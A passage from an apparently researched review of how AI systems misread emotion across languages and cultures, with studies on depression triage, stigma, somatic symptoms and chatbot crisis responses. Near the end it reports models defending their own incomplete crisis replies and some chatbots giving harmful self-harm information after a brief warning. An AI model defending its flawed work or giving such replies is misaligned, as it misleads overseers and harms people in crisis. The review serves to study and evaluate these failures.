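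The study can't show whether a word means something different in Chinese, because each translated word has the same scores as its English original. If Chinese speakers found their word for "sad" more unpleasant than English speakers find "sad", the analysis would still treat the two as equal. Cho and colleagues chose this approach after trying a lexicon of Chinese words, because its makers had used a different method and its scores might not have been comparable with the English ones. They measured which words people use, whereas Bann and Bryson had tried to measure shifts in how people use the same word.

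Some of the difference may also come from what people were writing about. The most agitated negative posts on Twitter were mainly swearing, while those on Weibo often discussed police and crime. Weibo posts were also longer and subject to censorship. The researchers recruited Twitter users through a paid survey but found Weibo users by following links between friends. There may still be a cultural difference, but these other differences make the two slopes a poor basis for calibrating a distress detector.

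### Five explanations for the same gap

Suppose researchers ask people how unpleasant it is to be "sad", on a scale from 1 to 9. The average is 7 in one country and 6 in another. There are at least five possible explanations:

| Explanation | What is happening in the second country | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Different feelings | Sadness really is less unpleasant there | People also do less to avoid or end it |
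| Different word meaning | The local word covers milder states | The gap affects this word but not the same situations described without it |
| Response style | People avoid the ends of scales | Ratings of very pleasant words are also closer to the middle |
| Translation of the scale | The local word for "unpleasant" is stronger | Bilingual people give different ratings in each language |
| Sampling | The volunteers were mostly students | The gap shrinks when researchers match people by age and education |

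Only a difference in word meaning clearly calls for changing the word's score. A difference in feeling might call for a different response to someone who is sad. The other three are faults in the measurement. Several can occur together, and tests of measurement invariance (whether a score means the same thing in each group) can help separate them.

*Is a picture worth the same emotions everywhere?*, by Berezina, Lee and colleagues (2024), shows that emotional ratings can differ between populations even without emotion words. They asked 409 Malaysians to rate pictures from a set of 1,356 that Europeans had already rated. On scales from 1 to 9, the Malaysians' average valence rating was 0.43 points lower than the Europeans', and their average arousal rating was 0.11 points higher.

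Berezina and colleagues cite considerable evidence that Asian participants may rate emotional pictures less intensely than Americans do. But a habit of choosing ratings near the middle of the scale wouldn't explain the study's own results. Average valence was 5.40 in Europe and 4.97 in Malaysia, so the habit would have had to pull almost every Malaysian rating to the midpoint of 5. Average arousal was slightly farther from the midpoint in Malaysia than in Europe.

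The scale is a more plausible explanation. Berezina and colleagues reworded the questions to make them clearer for non-native English speakers, for example by changing "Confronted with this image, you are feeling" to "This picture makes me feel". Their sample also consisted mostly of university students and staff with good English, who may not react like other Malaysians. A real difference in feeling is also possible, but the comparison can't isolate it.

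Researchers can remove many differences in scale use by standardising scores within each country, as the video researchers did with facial intensity. But this also removes any real difference in average severity. If people in one clinic are more depressed than those in another, standardising scores within each clinic will give both groups the same average score.

### Which labels differ, and by how much

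The evidence suggests that the meanings of labels for common, clear-cut emotions differ only slightly between populations, at least among people in industrialised societies. In the English and Japanese surveys, the words for fear and sadness applied to much the same events. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* reports that 12 emotion words, including those for anger, fear, sadness, pain and tiredness, matched the same facial expressions in six countries and four languages. Some of its researchers also worked on the video study. The results for "distress", "disappointment" and "calmness" were consistent across the countries but not statistically significant in Ethiopia, so they are less certain.

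Larger differences are plausible for words that cover several kinds of suffering. "Unhappiness" can mean something closer to despair or to anger, much as "frustration" does in Soriano and Ogarkova's research. "Depressed" matters more in triage than either word, but the direct evidence that its meaning differs is still mainly Bann and Bryson's small analysis of tweets.

The difference in valence is harder to quantify. The Malaysian gap of 0.43 points would be about 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1, but it comes from ratings of pictures and may partly reflect the wording of the questions. If the gap for an emotion word were that size, and individual ratings varied as much as in the earlier lexicon example, a local score would beat the shared one only with 14 or more raters. These studies neither establish nor rule out a gap of 0.3 for a common distress word.

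Arousal scores are less trustworthy than valence scores when compared across languages. They were the least consistent scores in the English and Japanese surveys and in much of the fieldwork, either because people differ or because they understand the question differently. A developer would be wise not to base a triage decision on whether a message sounds agitated or calm until native speakers have rated the local words on a scale that they understand in the same way.

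The largest difference in the fieldwork was whether people used an emotion label at all. If someone says a relative cries all day, correcting the coordinates of "sad" won't help a system that relies on that word.

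## Whether misread labels change mental-health triage

A clinic can tolerate software that slightly mislabels patients' unhappiness, as long as the people who most need help are still called first. In the earlier invented example, a one-point difference in wording caused the software to miss half of the people at risk in one group, but real systems may do better or worse.

Suppose a woman writes in Chinese that her chest feels tight and she can't sleep, and triage software puts her near the back of the queue. The software may process Chinese poorly, which more Chinese training data could fix. It may process the words correctly but fail to link them to depression, which people in China often describe through physical symptoms. Examples from Chinese patients could fix that. Or it may detect depression but still set a higher threshold for urgent care, because its Chinese training text came from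 a society where fewer people see a therapist. That threshold is a judgement about who should get help, and it could remain even if the software processed Chinese perfectly.

### The same posts in English and Chinese

In the most direct test, reported in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu (2026) gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B the same social media posts in English and in Chinese translation. The models rated the depression in each post as minimal, mild, moderate or severe, following instructions in the same language as the post. Each model rated every post 30 times in each language, and Xu and Hu kept the most common answer.

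| | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | Qwen3, English | Qwen3, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.446 | 0.433 | 0.447 | 0.417 |
| Posts rated too low | 18.5% | 21.7% | 12.4% | 15.4% |
| Posts rated too high | 36.9% | 35.0% | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| Posts rated too low in this language only | 11 | 43 | 17 | 46 |

GPT-4o was about equally accurate in both languages. But when it underestimated a post in only one of them, that language was Chinese about four times out of five (last row).

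That ratio makes the effect sound bigger than it is. The rates and counts imply about 1,000 posts, so switching to Chinese added roughly 30 underestimates per 1,000 posts for each model. Both models overestimated severity more often than they underestimated it in both languages. GPT-4o's ratings averaged 0.29 of a level too high in English and 0.21 too high in Chinese, so its average was closer to correct in Chinese. But Xu and Hu found the largest downward shift among moderate and severe posts, where an underestimate is most dangerous. A tool that puts more than half of all posts in the wrong category would be a poor basis for triage in either language.

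The effect of the shift also depends on how a clinic uses the ratings. If every patient writes in Chinese and staff call the highest-rated patients first, lowering every rating equally does not change the order. The shift does harm when English and Chinese messages share one queue, or when the clinic refers only patients rated above a fixed level.

The cause of the shift is unclear. The correct ratings belong to the English originals, so if a translation softened a post, a lower rating might be accurate for the translated version. When Xu and Hu used a second translation program, Qwen3 still underestimated 33 posts only in Chinese, compared with 10 only in English. For GPT-4o the counts were 24 and 15, a difference that chance could easily produce.

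The instructions weren't quite equivalent, either. In English, clear suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide) was enough for a "severe" rating. The Chinese definition listed clear suicidal intent, a plan or recent self-harm, but not ideation. "Mild" meant only a mild effect on daily life in English, while in Chinese it covered people who could keep up only part of their daily routine. Both differences would push a model towards lower ratings in Chinese, and they remained when Xu and Hu changed the translator. Some of the shift may therefore come from unintended differences in the prompt's standards.

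Both models are also well behind the best current ones, so the result doesn't establish how large the gap is today. It is still a good reason to test a triage tool separately in each language.

### Stigma and the advice to see a therapist

Xu and Hu suspected that Chinese prompts bring in social attitudes along with the language, since earlier research has linked mental illness in Chinese society with shame and loss of face. To check, they had both models answer six standard measures of stigma, and repeated every item 100 times in each language. Higher averages mean more stigma:

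| What the measure covers | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | Qwen3, English | Qwen3, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How most people see former patients (1–7) | 3.65 | 3.85 | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| Own attitude to mental illness (1–7) | 4.39 | 4.44 | 4.38 | 4.53 |
| Keeping a distance from people in short stories (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.92 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| How most people see depression (1–6) | 2.21 | 2.73 | 3.00 | 3.14 |
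| Own attitude to depression (1–6) | 1.33 | 1.55 | 2.00 | 2.44 |
| Shame about seeking help (1–5) | 2.33 | 2.86 | 2.20 | 2.41 |
| Attitudes of health professionals (1–5) | 1.75 | 2.20 | 2.40 | 2.56 |

Thirteen of the 14 comparisons point the same way, and the other is a tie. The reported significance levels deserve less weight, because the researchers set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so the 100 repetitions mostly produced the same answer. With more random variation, 12 of the 14 differences still pointed the same way.

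A second task tested whether the models could recognise stigma in other people's words. Participants in the original interviews had talked to a chatbot about Avery, a fictional employee with mental-health difficulties, and one of them worried about a "possible violent outburst". Both models missed more stigma in Chinese. GPT-4o caught 46.6% of the stigmatising conversations in English and 42.8% in Chinese, and Qwen3's drop was larger, from 54.7% to 44.1%. The models raised few false alarms, since about 93% or more of the conversations they flagged were stigmatising, with no significant difference between languages.

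This task doesn't involve sorting patients, so it bears on triage only indirectly. Xu and Hu also didn't test whether stigma in a model's answers causes the model to underestimate depression. In their results, Qwen3's answers shifted less than GPT-4o's on five of the seven scores, but its recall fell more, which suggests that the link isn't simple.

A separate experiment looked at what a model would do about a possible case of depression. Jia, Lam and Wang (2026), in *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, used a message from a friend who can't concentrate and has "no energy". They varied the language of the prompt and, separately, whether the model was to answer as someone from China or the United States. ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 then rated the friend's depression and their own likelihood of recommending a therapist, both from 0 to 100:

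| | English prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, depression | 68.2 | 66.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o, recommending a therapist | 81.2 | 72.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, depression | 62.9 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, recommending a therapist | 70.0 | 46.1 |

ChatGPT-4o rated the friend as about equally depressed in English and Chinese, but its likelihood of recommending a therapist was 9 points lower in Chinese. An evaluation that checked only the depression rating would have missed most of the effect. If a service made referrals at a score of 75, the average answer would lead to a referral in English but not in Chinese.

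Country had a different effect from language. ChatGPT-4o rated the friend slightly more depressed in the Chinese setting (68.6) than in the American one (66.3), whereas the Chinese language lowered the rating. DeepSeek was more likely to recommend a therapist in the American setting. A developer who treated writing in Chinese and living in China as the same thing could therefore correct the wrong error.

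Jia and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Chinese-English bilinguals also held more positive attitudes towards mental-health issues when they read a scenario in English. The models may therefore have imitated people fairly well, since the prompt told them to answer as someone with a particular background would. That is a problem only if a clinic wants professional advice and instead gets the answer a reluctant friend would give. One short message is also weak evidence about depression in general. DeepSeek's rating of exactly 40 in all 200 Chinese trials looks more like a quirk of that model than a considered judgement.

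A patient's country alone can change an AI model's suicide risk rating. In *Can large language models be sensitive to culture suicide risk assessment?*, Levkovich, Shinan-Altman and Elyoseph (2024) gave ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 descriptions of people from Greece, which has a low suicide rate, and South Korea, which has a high one. ChatGPT-4 rated the South Korean characters at higher risk of a severe suicide attempt and of dying from one, but not at higher risk of suicidal thoughts or of attempting suicide.

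Levkovich and colleagues treat this as sensitivity to culture, but it could equally be a national statistic applied to an individual. A higher national rate gives some information about a stranger, but a clinician who knows that a patient has a suicide plan learns little more from the patient's nationality. A triage rule based on national rates would also give Greek patients lower priority because they are Greek.

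### When patients describe the body first

Clinicians have long noticed that depression can look different in China. Ryder, Yang and Heine, in *Somatization vs. Psychologization of Emotional Distress*, describe a 1993 survey of 19,223 people in seven regions of China, in which only 16, or about one in 1,200, reported ever having had a mood disorder. This rate was far below those in North America, so either depression was extraordinarily rare or the survey missed most cases.

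In 1980 the psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman interviewed 100 patients at a hospital in Hunan whose doctors had diagnosed neurasthenia, or "weakness of nerves", a common diagnosis in China at the time. By American criteria, 87 of them had depression. Headaches were a chief complaint for 90 per cent and insomnia for 78 per cent, but depressed mood for only 9 per cent. Software that looked for sadness in what these patients first said would have missed nearly all of them. Software that copied their doctors' diagnoses would also have missed the depression, although it might still have flagged them as ill.

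Kleinman had no Western patients for comparison, but later researchers did. In a 2001 study that Ryder and colleagues review, 60 per cent of Malaysian Chinese outpatients with depression named a bodily symptom as their main complaint, against 13 per cent of Australians of European descent. In 2008, Ryder, Yang, Heine and others compared Chinese and Euro-Canadian patients. According to *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (Sakai, An and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese patients reported more bodily (somatic) symptoms in interviews and in their own accounts of their problems, while the Euro-Canadians emphasised psychological ones.

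The difference varies with how clinicians ask, so a free-text box and a questionnaire could give different pictures of the same person. Ryder and colleagues distinguish three explanations in their review, and each has different consequences for triage:

- **Patients may feel depression mainly in the body.** More questions about mood wouldn't bring out much, so the software would have to recognise the bodily pattern itself.
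- **Patients may feel low as well but consider the pain or fatigue more important.** A thorough interview would then reveal both.
- **Patients may hide low mood because of stigma.** They might mention it once they trust whoever is asking.

Critics of emotion inference prefer asking the person. That should work well in the second case and may work in the third, but it would do little in the first unless the questions covered the body as well as mood.

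Doctors' standards also differ. Sakai and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Indian psychiatrists prioritized symptoms such as pain and poor sleep, while American psychiatrists prioritized thoughts and feelings such as pessimism about the future. A system trained on Indian doctors' decisions could therefore rank the same patients differently from one trained on American doctors' decisions, even if both interpreted the patients' words correctly.

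### What models expect a depressed person to say

Sakai and colleagues tested whether language models had learned this difference. They told each model to play a depressed person from one of six countries (the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, China and India) and choose that person's symptoms from a list of 14. Five were somatic, such as fatigue and disturbed sleep, and nine were psychological. The models could choose one, three or five symptoms, and some prompts told them to consider the person's culture.

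The measure was simple:

alignment = share of somatic choices for Eastern personas − share for Western personas

If a model chose somatic symptoms 45 per cent of the time for the Eastern countries and 35 per cent for the Western ones, its alignment would be 0.10, which matches the clinical pattern because it is positive.

With English prompts, only three of 30 model-prompt combinations clearly matched it. When the models could choose several symptoms, most differences between East and West were 0.05 or less in either direction. The models largely described depression the same way across regions. They chose fatigue 62 per cent of the times they could have, depressed mood 59 per cent, and suicidal ideas close to zero.

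That last figure doesn't show that the models would ignore someone who said they wanted to die. The task asked for typical symptoms of depression, and many depressed people aren't suicidal. Sakai and colleagues also suggest that safety training may suppress the answer. Because of safety training, MentaLLaMA, a model that other researchers had built for mental-health analysis, consistently failed to give valid answers, so Sakai and colleagues dropped it.

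Prompts in Japanese, Chinese and Hindi moved 15 of the 30 combinations closer to the clinical pattern, but the improvement was statistically significant for only one model, a small version of DeepSeek, and GPT-4o got worse. The improvement is also hard to interpret because the researchers compared Eastern personas in local languages with Western personas in English. If a Chinese prompt led a model to pick more somatic symptoms for everyone, including Americans, the score would rise just as much.

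A model that fails this test by misjudging what the average Chinese patient would say first can still recognise depression in someone who reports exhaustion, a symptom all the models except DeepSeek seem to favour or accept readily. But one that passes because it has learned the pattern as a rule might discount a Chinese patient who says plainly that she feels worthless. Sakai and colleagues warn that the East–West contrast hides differences within regions and between individuals. Four of their five usable models were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

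### Tests on real people's language

Researchers can use translated posts and fictional patients to isolate one factor at a time, but these lack the slang, mixed languages and unfinished thoughts of real messages. Three studies used language from people whose depression the researchers could check in at least some way.

Ali, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse Perspectives, Divergent Models*, collected posts from English-language Twitter users in seven countries. They searched for statements such as "I am depressed", checked by hand which seemed genuine, and identified 267 depressed users and 264 others for comparison. They then trained models on two standard Twitter datasets and tested them on these users. The best model detected 90 per cent of the depressed users in the United States, Britain and Australia, but only 48 per cent of those in India, Nigeria, the Philippines and South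 Africa.

The study also reports F1 scores, which imply that the model's precision was about 0.55 in the richer countries and 0.67 in the others. If each group had roughly as many comparison users as depressed ones, the model wrongly flagged about three quarters of the comparison users in the richer countries and about a quarter in the others. So it detected more depression in Britain and America largely because it labelled most users there as depressed.

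Training on the other dataset gave more convincing evidence of a gap. The same type of model then had a recall of 0.45 in the richer countries and 0.17 in the rest, with precision around 0.8 in both. It missed a larger share of depressed people in the second group, and this was not explained by a more cautious threshold that also spared healthy users many more false alarms.

Some of those misses probably came from weak language ability. Ali and colleagues found that some misclassified users switched between English and another language, even though the researchers had selected accounts that posted mainly in English. Users also wrote about different things. Words like "god" were common among Nigerian and Indian users, while "work" and "day" ranked high in the richer countries. The study doesn't show how much each factor contributed, and its figures for individual countries are uncertain. Nigeria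 had 15 depressed users, so the best model's recall of 0.33 there means it found five of them. Although these systems are now outdated, recall still needs to be checked by country.

A gap can also appear within one country and language. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (2024), Rai, Stade and colleagues studied Facebook posts from 868 Black and White Americans matched by age and gender. Participants completed the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire. Among White participants, those with more severe depression used "I", "me" and "my" more often, a pattern many earlier studies had reported. Among Black participants, the use of these words was unrelated to depression.

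A model trained on White participants' posts predicted depression scores with a correlation of 0.392 for White participants but only 0.132 for Black participants. It therefore explained about 15 per cent of the variation in White participants' scores but under 2 per cent in Black participants' scores. Unfamiliar vocabulary is unlikely to be the main reason, because a model trained only on Black participants' posts did no better than the first model on other Black participants (0.126). It predicted White participants' scores somewhat better (0.204) than Black participants' scores.

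One explanation Rai and colleagues offer is that depression may not show in Black people's language. In a reply, *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, De Freitas (2024) objects that the result may have more to do with Facebook than with how Black people express depression. People who expect prejudice have good reason to keep mental illness out of public posts, and they may talk about it openly in private. This seems the more plausible explanation. Rai and colleagues also accept that markers they didn't examine, such as tone of voice, might work better. If De Freitas is right, a private chatbot might pick up signs that a social media monitor can't. Either way, a clinic that relied on the usual markers could barely tell which of its Black patients were most depressed.

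*Exploring biases related to the use of large language models* (Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues, 2025) used recorded speech from people with a history of depression in London, Barcelona and Amsterdam. Participants talked about something they were looking forward to in the coming week and filled in an eight-question version of the same questionnaire. Software transcribed the recordings, and seven language models then had to use the untranslated transcripts to separate people who scored 10 or more from those who scored less.

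The researchers measured average recall across the two severity groups, where 50 per cent is what guessing would give. Averaged over the seven models, the scores were as follows:

| | English | Spanish | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of high and low severity | 62% | 68% | 61% |
| Also balanced by age | 65% | 51% | 58% |

The models performed best in Spanish until the researchers balanced the speakers' ages, when performance fell to about the level of guessing. The models may have been picking up age differences in the Spanish recordings, but the samples are too small to be sure. Each experiment used 208 recordings and kept about 31 for testing, so one recording could move a score by around 3 points. The recordings were also short, averaging about 30 words about next weekend, and depression is rarely obvious from so little speech.

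Perez-Toro and colleagues found that language made a statistically significant difference for six of the seven models. They suggest that the models generally did best in English because they had been trained on more of it. That explanation fits the age-balanced results better than the other results. The models, which include BERT and GPT-2, are also very old by current standards. The study shows fairly well that a ranking of languages can reverse when researchers change who is in the sample. A triage developer who saw poor results for Spanish would need to check the patients' ages before blaming the language or the culture.

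### What one message leaves out

Even a model that knows the language and local idioms can make mistakes if it sees only one message. In *SuiChat-CN*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 13,312 conversation segments from 1,406 users in 20 public Chinese Telegram group chats about suicide. Its six categories range from no risk to encouraging others to kill themselves.

In one example, a user writes about dying and suicide, but a friend's reply makes clear that she has just lost a game, and psychologists rated her as low risk. In another, a user talks of wanting to "leave" and uses harmless-looking slang, but his other messages describe life as meaningless, and the psychologists rated him as high risk. A keyword filter would have sent help to the first user instead of the second. Across the dataset, 37.6 per cent of high-risk segments contained no explicit signal, only hints such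 as slang, abbreviations or Chinese words that sound like other words.

Wang and colleagues conclude that context is essential, but their own results make it look merely useful. They compared models that saw the conversation with models that saw only the suspicious message, giving both some solved examples first. The scores are F1 multiplied by 100:

| Model | With the conversation | Suspicious message only |
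|---|---|---|
| Seed-OSS-36B | 77.3 | 71.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.4 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 | 72.0 | 69.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 64.8 |

Most models lost between 3 and 6 points without the conversation, and two gained slightly. The dataset probably understates how much context helps. Many of the labels came from a vote among 17 language models, and Wang and colleagues left out the 36 per cent of cases where the vote produced no agreement, which are likely to include the messages hardest to read without context. Every segment also began with a message containing a word on the researchers' list of warning signs, so the test excluded anyone who never used one.

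Some triage errors that look cultural may occur because the model had too little context. Before building a new model for Chinese patients, a developer could give the existing model the previous 20 messages and see how many errors remain.

### From a wrong rating to a missed patient

None of these studies tracked outcomes such as hospital admissions or suicide attempts. Xu and Hu counted a rating as wrong when it disagreed with a label on a post. Ali and colleagues relied on people's public statements about themselves, and Wang and colleagues relied on other readers' judgements. The Rai and Perez-Toro studies used questionnaires. All of these measures are proxies for clinical need, and each could carry its own cultural differences. For example, a patient who plays down her distress in a message may also play it down on a questionnaire. The software and the questionnaire would then agree,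 and both would be wrong.

The studies also tested models on their own. In a clinic, a nurse might notice that a "mild" case sounds serious and call the patient anyway. How often that happens would depend on whether anyone reads the messages the software ranks last.

Perez-Toro and colleagues' recordings come from a project that followed people with depression over time to see whether speech and other remote measurements could predict a relapse. Researchers could use such data to check whether a model that rates one language group as less depressed also misses more of that group's relapses. But the project covered three European languages, so it couldn't show what happens to the woman who writes in Chinese about her chest.

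## Misread feelings in chatbots and content moderation

A chatbot replies within seconds, usually with nobody checking, and a moderation system can hide a post before anyone has read it. By contrast, a patient whose message a clinic has ranked too low may still get a call from a nurse. Chatbots and moderation systems can misread what someone feels, or identify the feeling correctly and respond badly. A better emotion model would reduce misreadings but do little about bad responses, so its usefulness depends on how common each problem is.

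### The same scene in seven languages

White lanterns suggest mourning to many people in East Asia, but someone from elsewhere might find them peaceful or even festive. *Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce CEDAR, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) built from situations that may evoke different emotions in different cultures. CEDAR has 1,566 scenarios, of which 1,166 are text only and 400 include an image. Each appears in seven languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Swahili), for a total of 10,962 items. A model has to choose which of 14 emotions the person in the scenario would feel.

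Dai and colleagues found their scenarios in five steps:

1. GPT-4.5 turned statements about customs and everyday life into about 42,000 short stories, each with a question about how someone feels.
2. Another model rewrote the stories to address the reader as "you" and deleted phrases that named an emotion.
3. Three models answered every question in every language. The researchers dropped questions on which all three disagreed within a language, and questions that got the same majority answer in every language. About 7,000 text questions remained.
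4. From each group of similar stories, the researchers kept the one whose answers were most spread out over the circumplex.
5. GPT-4.5 translated the stories from English, and native speakers checked the translations. At least five native speakers of each language then chose an emotion for each item, and the majority choice became the correct answer.

The correct answer in Japanese is therefore the one most Japanese raters chose, even if Spanish raters chose another for the same story. Dai and colleagues tested 17 models. This is the percentage of text items that five of them got right:

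| Language | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Qwen3-VL-235B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58 | 54 | 55 | 62 | 54 |
| Spanish | 53 | 45 | 53 | 34 | 49 |
| Arabic | 51 | 47 | 48 | 50 | 39 |
| Hindi | 51 | 47 | 49 | 44 | 47 |
| Swahili | 46 | 50 | 38 | 38 | 43 |
| Chinese | 43 | 40 | 43 | 48 | 41 |
| Japanese | 36 | 43 | 37 | 30 | 36 |

All five did best in English, and four did worst in Japanese. Random guessing would score about 7 per cent, but a program that answered "embarrassment" to every Japanese question would score 28 per cent, almost as much as Claude. Disagreement among Japanese raters doesn't explain the low scores. When extra native speakers labelled a sample of the text items, agreement (measured by F1) averaged 0.75 in Japanese and 0.81 in English.

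The scoring was strict, though, because it counted only the raters' most common answer as correct. When Dai and colleagues also accepted the second most common answer, Claude's score in Japanese rose from 0.30 to 0.58, and the gap between its English and Spanish scores shrank from 28 points to 6. Many of its errors were answers that a minority of native speakers had also given.

These figures don't show how often a chatbot misreads people in everyday conversation, because Dai and colleagues deliberately picked scenarios likely to divide cultures. If one everyday situation in 20 were like this, a model that got 40 per cent of those right and 90 per cent of the rest would be 87.5 per cent accurate overall. The scenarios were also selected using disagreement between models' answers, not people's, so some may have been included because the models were inconsistent across languages. An earlier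 benchmark, *CULEMO* (2025), covers six languages and isn't limited to situations that divide cultures, so it is less open to the objection about selection.

Dai and colleagues also varied the prompt language independently of the items' language. Gemma 3 answered 30 per cent of the Japanese items with images correctly when prompted in Japanese, 39 per cent when prompted in Arabic and 44 per cent when prompted in English. The researchers suspect that a Japanese prompt brings out stereotypes about Japan. Gemma may also follow English instructions better, although that wouldn't explain why it did better with Arabic prompts than Japanese ones. Developers who automatically switch a chatbot's instructions into the user's language could be making it worse at reading emotions.

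### Loud emotions and quiet distress

The models' mistakes had a pattern. Dai and colleagues divided the 14 emotions among the four quarters of the circumplex and calculated a model's bias towards each quarter as

(model's answers in the quarter − raters' answers in the quarter) / all items.

The models generally chose high-arousal emotions more often than the raters did, and low-arousal ones less often. On the text items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose unpleasant high-arousal emotions, such as anger and fear, 10.6 percentage points more often than the raters. GPT-4o chose pleasant high-arousal emotions, such as amusement and surprise, 14.2 percentage points more often.

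These two biases could affect a quietly distressed person differently. Someone who feels ashamed or empty may write in a flat, tired way. A chatbot that mistook this for fear would at least detect that something was wrong, though it might try to calm a person who has no energy left. If it inferred a pleasant emotion instead, it could miss the distress altogether.

The bias was most striking in Japanese text. Japanese raters chose sadness or embarrassment, the only two unpleasant, low-arousal options, for 396 of the 1,166 items, or 34 per cent. The models typically chose one of the two for only about 14 per cent. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models don't grasp the quieter emotions of Japanese culture.

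That is possible, but 326 of those 396 answers were "embarrassment", so the models may mostly have missed social awkwardness rather than sorrow. Embarrassment also isn't always a low-arousal state, and the 14 emotions don't include hopelessness, numbness or loneliness. The results are a good reason to test whether chatbots overlook quiet distress, but CEDAR hasn't tested this directly.

All the models in the comparison date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Evaluations of newer models have focused more on what a chatbot says to someone in crisis.

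### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

Chatbots have become better at responding to users in distress. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, published an evaluation of 77 versions of AI models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. Newer models responded much better to people in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled in less clear cases, such as creative writing or role play about suicide.

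In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) examined what was missing from chatbots' replies. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, they also revised an AI-drafted list of requirements for a good reply and weighted each requirement by importance. Twenty-five models then replied. Three AI judges decided by majority vote which requirements each reply met, and the judges agreed with individual clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with one another.

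The table shows the weighted percentage of requirements met. The best score in each row may belong to a different model:

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2 | 99.2 |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5 | 97.0 |
| Show compassion | 85.2 | 96.9 |
| Recognise the distress | 82.5 | 93.3 |
| Direct the person to help | 70.3 | 86.6 |
| De-escalate | 46.0 | 74.6 |
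| Give a safety disclaimer | 8.3 | 84.6 |

The disclaimer scores matter less than they seem to, because the drafting software listed a disclaimer as a requirement every time and clinicians often disagreed about whether a reply had met it. The low de-escalation scores are more worrying. The typical chatbot was warm and harmless but did less than half of what clinicians wanted it to do to calm the situation.

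Replies could also fall short after a model had recognised the crisis. Models met every recognition requirement in 36,337 conversations, counting three attempts by each model. In 35.3 per cent of these, the reply missed at least one step for connecting the person with help, such as naming a particular crisis service. Rein and colleagues checked 200 of these incomplete cases and found that 94.5 per cent offered a route to human help at some point and 77 per cent named a crisis line or emergency service. If that sample is typical, the user got no route to human help in about 2 per cent of the conversations in which a model fully recognised the crisis.

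Some of the missing steps may not have mattered much. The judges scored only the last reply, and in 21 per cent of the longer conversations in the sample, the chatbot had already suggested a route to help but didn't repeat it. Longer replies also scored higher, though someone in crisis may not read them in full. The top model's typical reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model, and adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh.

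Better recognition would not have supplied the missing steps. Rein and colleagues showed each model one of its own incomplete replies beside one that met the missing requirement. Models could usually identify the reply that met the requirement when they were told what it was. Without that information, they tended to choose their own, and for missing referral steps they explicitly defended the omission in 39.4 per cent of their explanations. Developers and clinicians may disagree about what a good reply contains. California's law, for example, requires a referral to a crisis service, so a reply might comply with it and still omit steps that the clinicians considered important.

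Of the 718 conversations, 713 had requirements for both recognition and referral. Each of the 25 models replied to these conversations three times, and 68 per cent of the 53,475 replies met every recognition requirement. The other 32 per cent probably include some replies in which the model detected the distress but didn't name it, since the clinicians disagreed about whether a reply has to do so.

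DistressBench covers only English, and its requirements are written for users who can call American crisis services. A chatbot could therefore score very well and still send someone in Nairobi to a number that doesn't work there.

### Distress hidden in a question

People in crisis don't always describe how they feel. Some ask a factual question about injuries or medicines and give no reason. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots often treated such questions as ordinary requests for information.

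The study used 2,046 English messages selected from 12 public mental-health datasets. GPT-4o mini labelled about 60 per cent of them "no crisis" and sorted the rest into six types of crisis, including suicidal ideation, self-harm and anxiety. Five models then replied to each message without special instructions, and GPT-4o mini rated the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

Harmful replies were rare overall, ranging from 0.26 per cent for GPT-5 nano to 2.79 per cent for Grok 4 Fast. But those averages include messages from people who weren't in crisis. For messages about self-harm, the rate was at most 1.2 per cent for GPT-5 nano but 17.5 per cent for Grok 4 Fast. Some of Grok's replies began with a brief warning and then gave the harmful information.

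Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues report that models gave neutral or even instructional answers to indirect messages that they could label as crises. In one case, a user asked whether they could hurt themselves without feeling pain. GPT-4o mini had labelled the message as self-harm, but it replied with a list of medical and psychological explanations and never asked why the person wanted to know.

The difference may come from the task. As a classifier, GPT-4o mini was given definitions of each type of crisis and told to look for them, but as a chatbot it was given only the message. If so, developers could run a separate crisis check before every reply, one of the safeguards Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest. Their evidence on indirect messages comes mainly from reading the replies, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

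According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the company mpathic found a similar weakness when it tested chatbots in long role plays. The chatbots handled explicit suicide risk better than less obvious cases. In the eating disorder tests, users presented some signs as dieting, discipline or fitness, and all the chatbots missed some of the subtler signs.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues studied only English-language messages from adults, so they couldn't test whether indirect distress is harder to detect in other languages. They did find that the chatbots commonly gave out American helpline numbers, even though the researchers ran the tests outside the United States. No emotion model would fix that, because the chatbot would need the user's location, which it could ask for, and an up-to-date list of local services.

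### Empathy in Korean and Japanese

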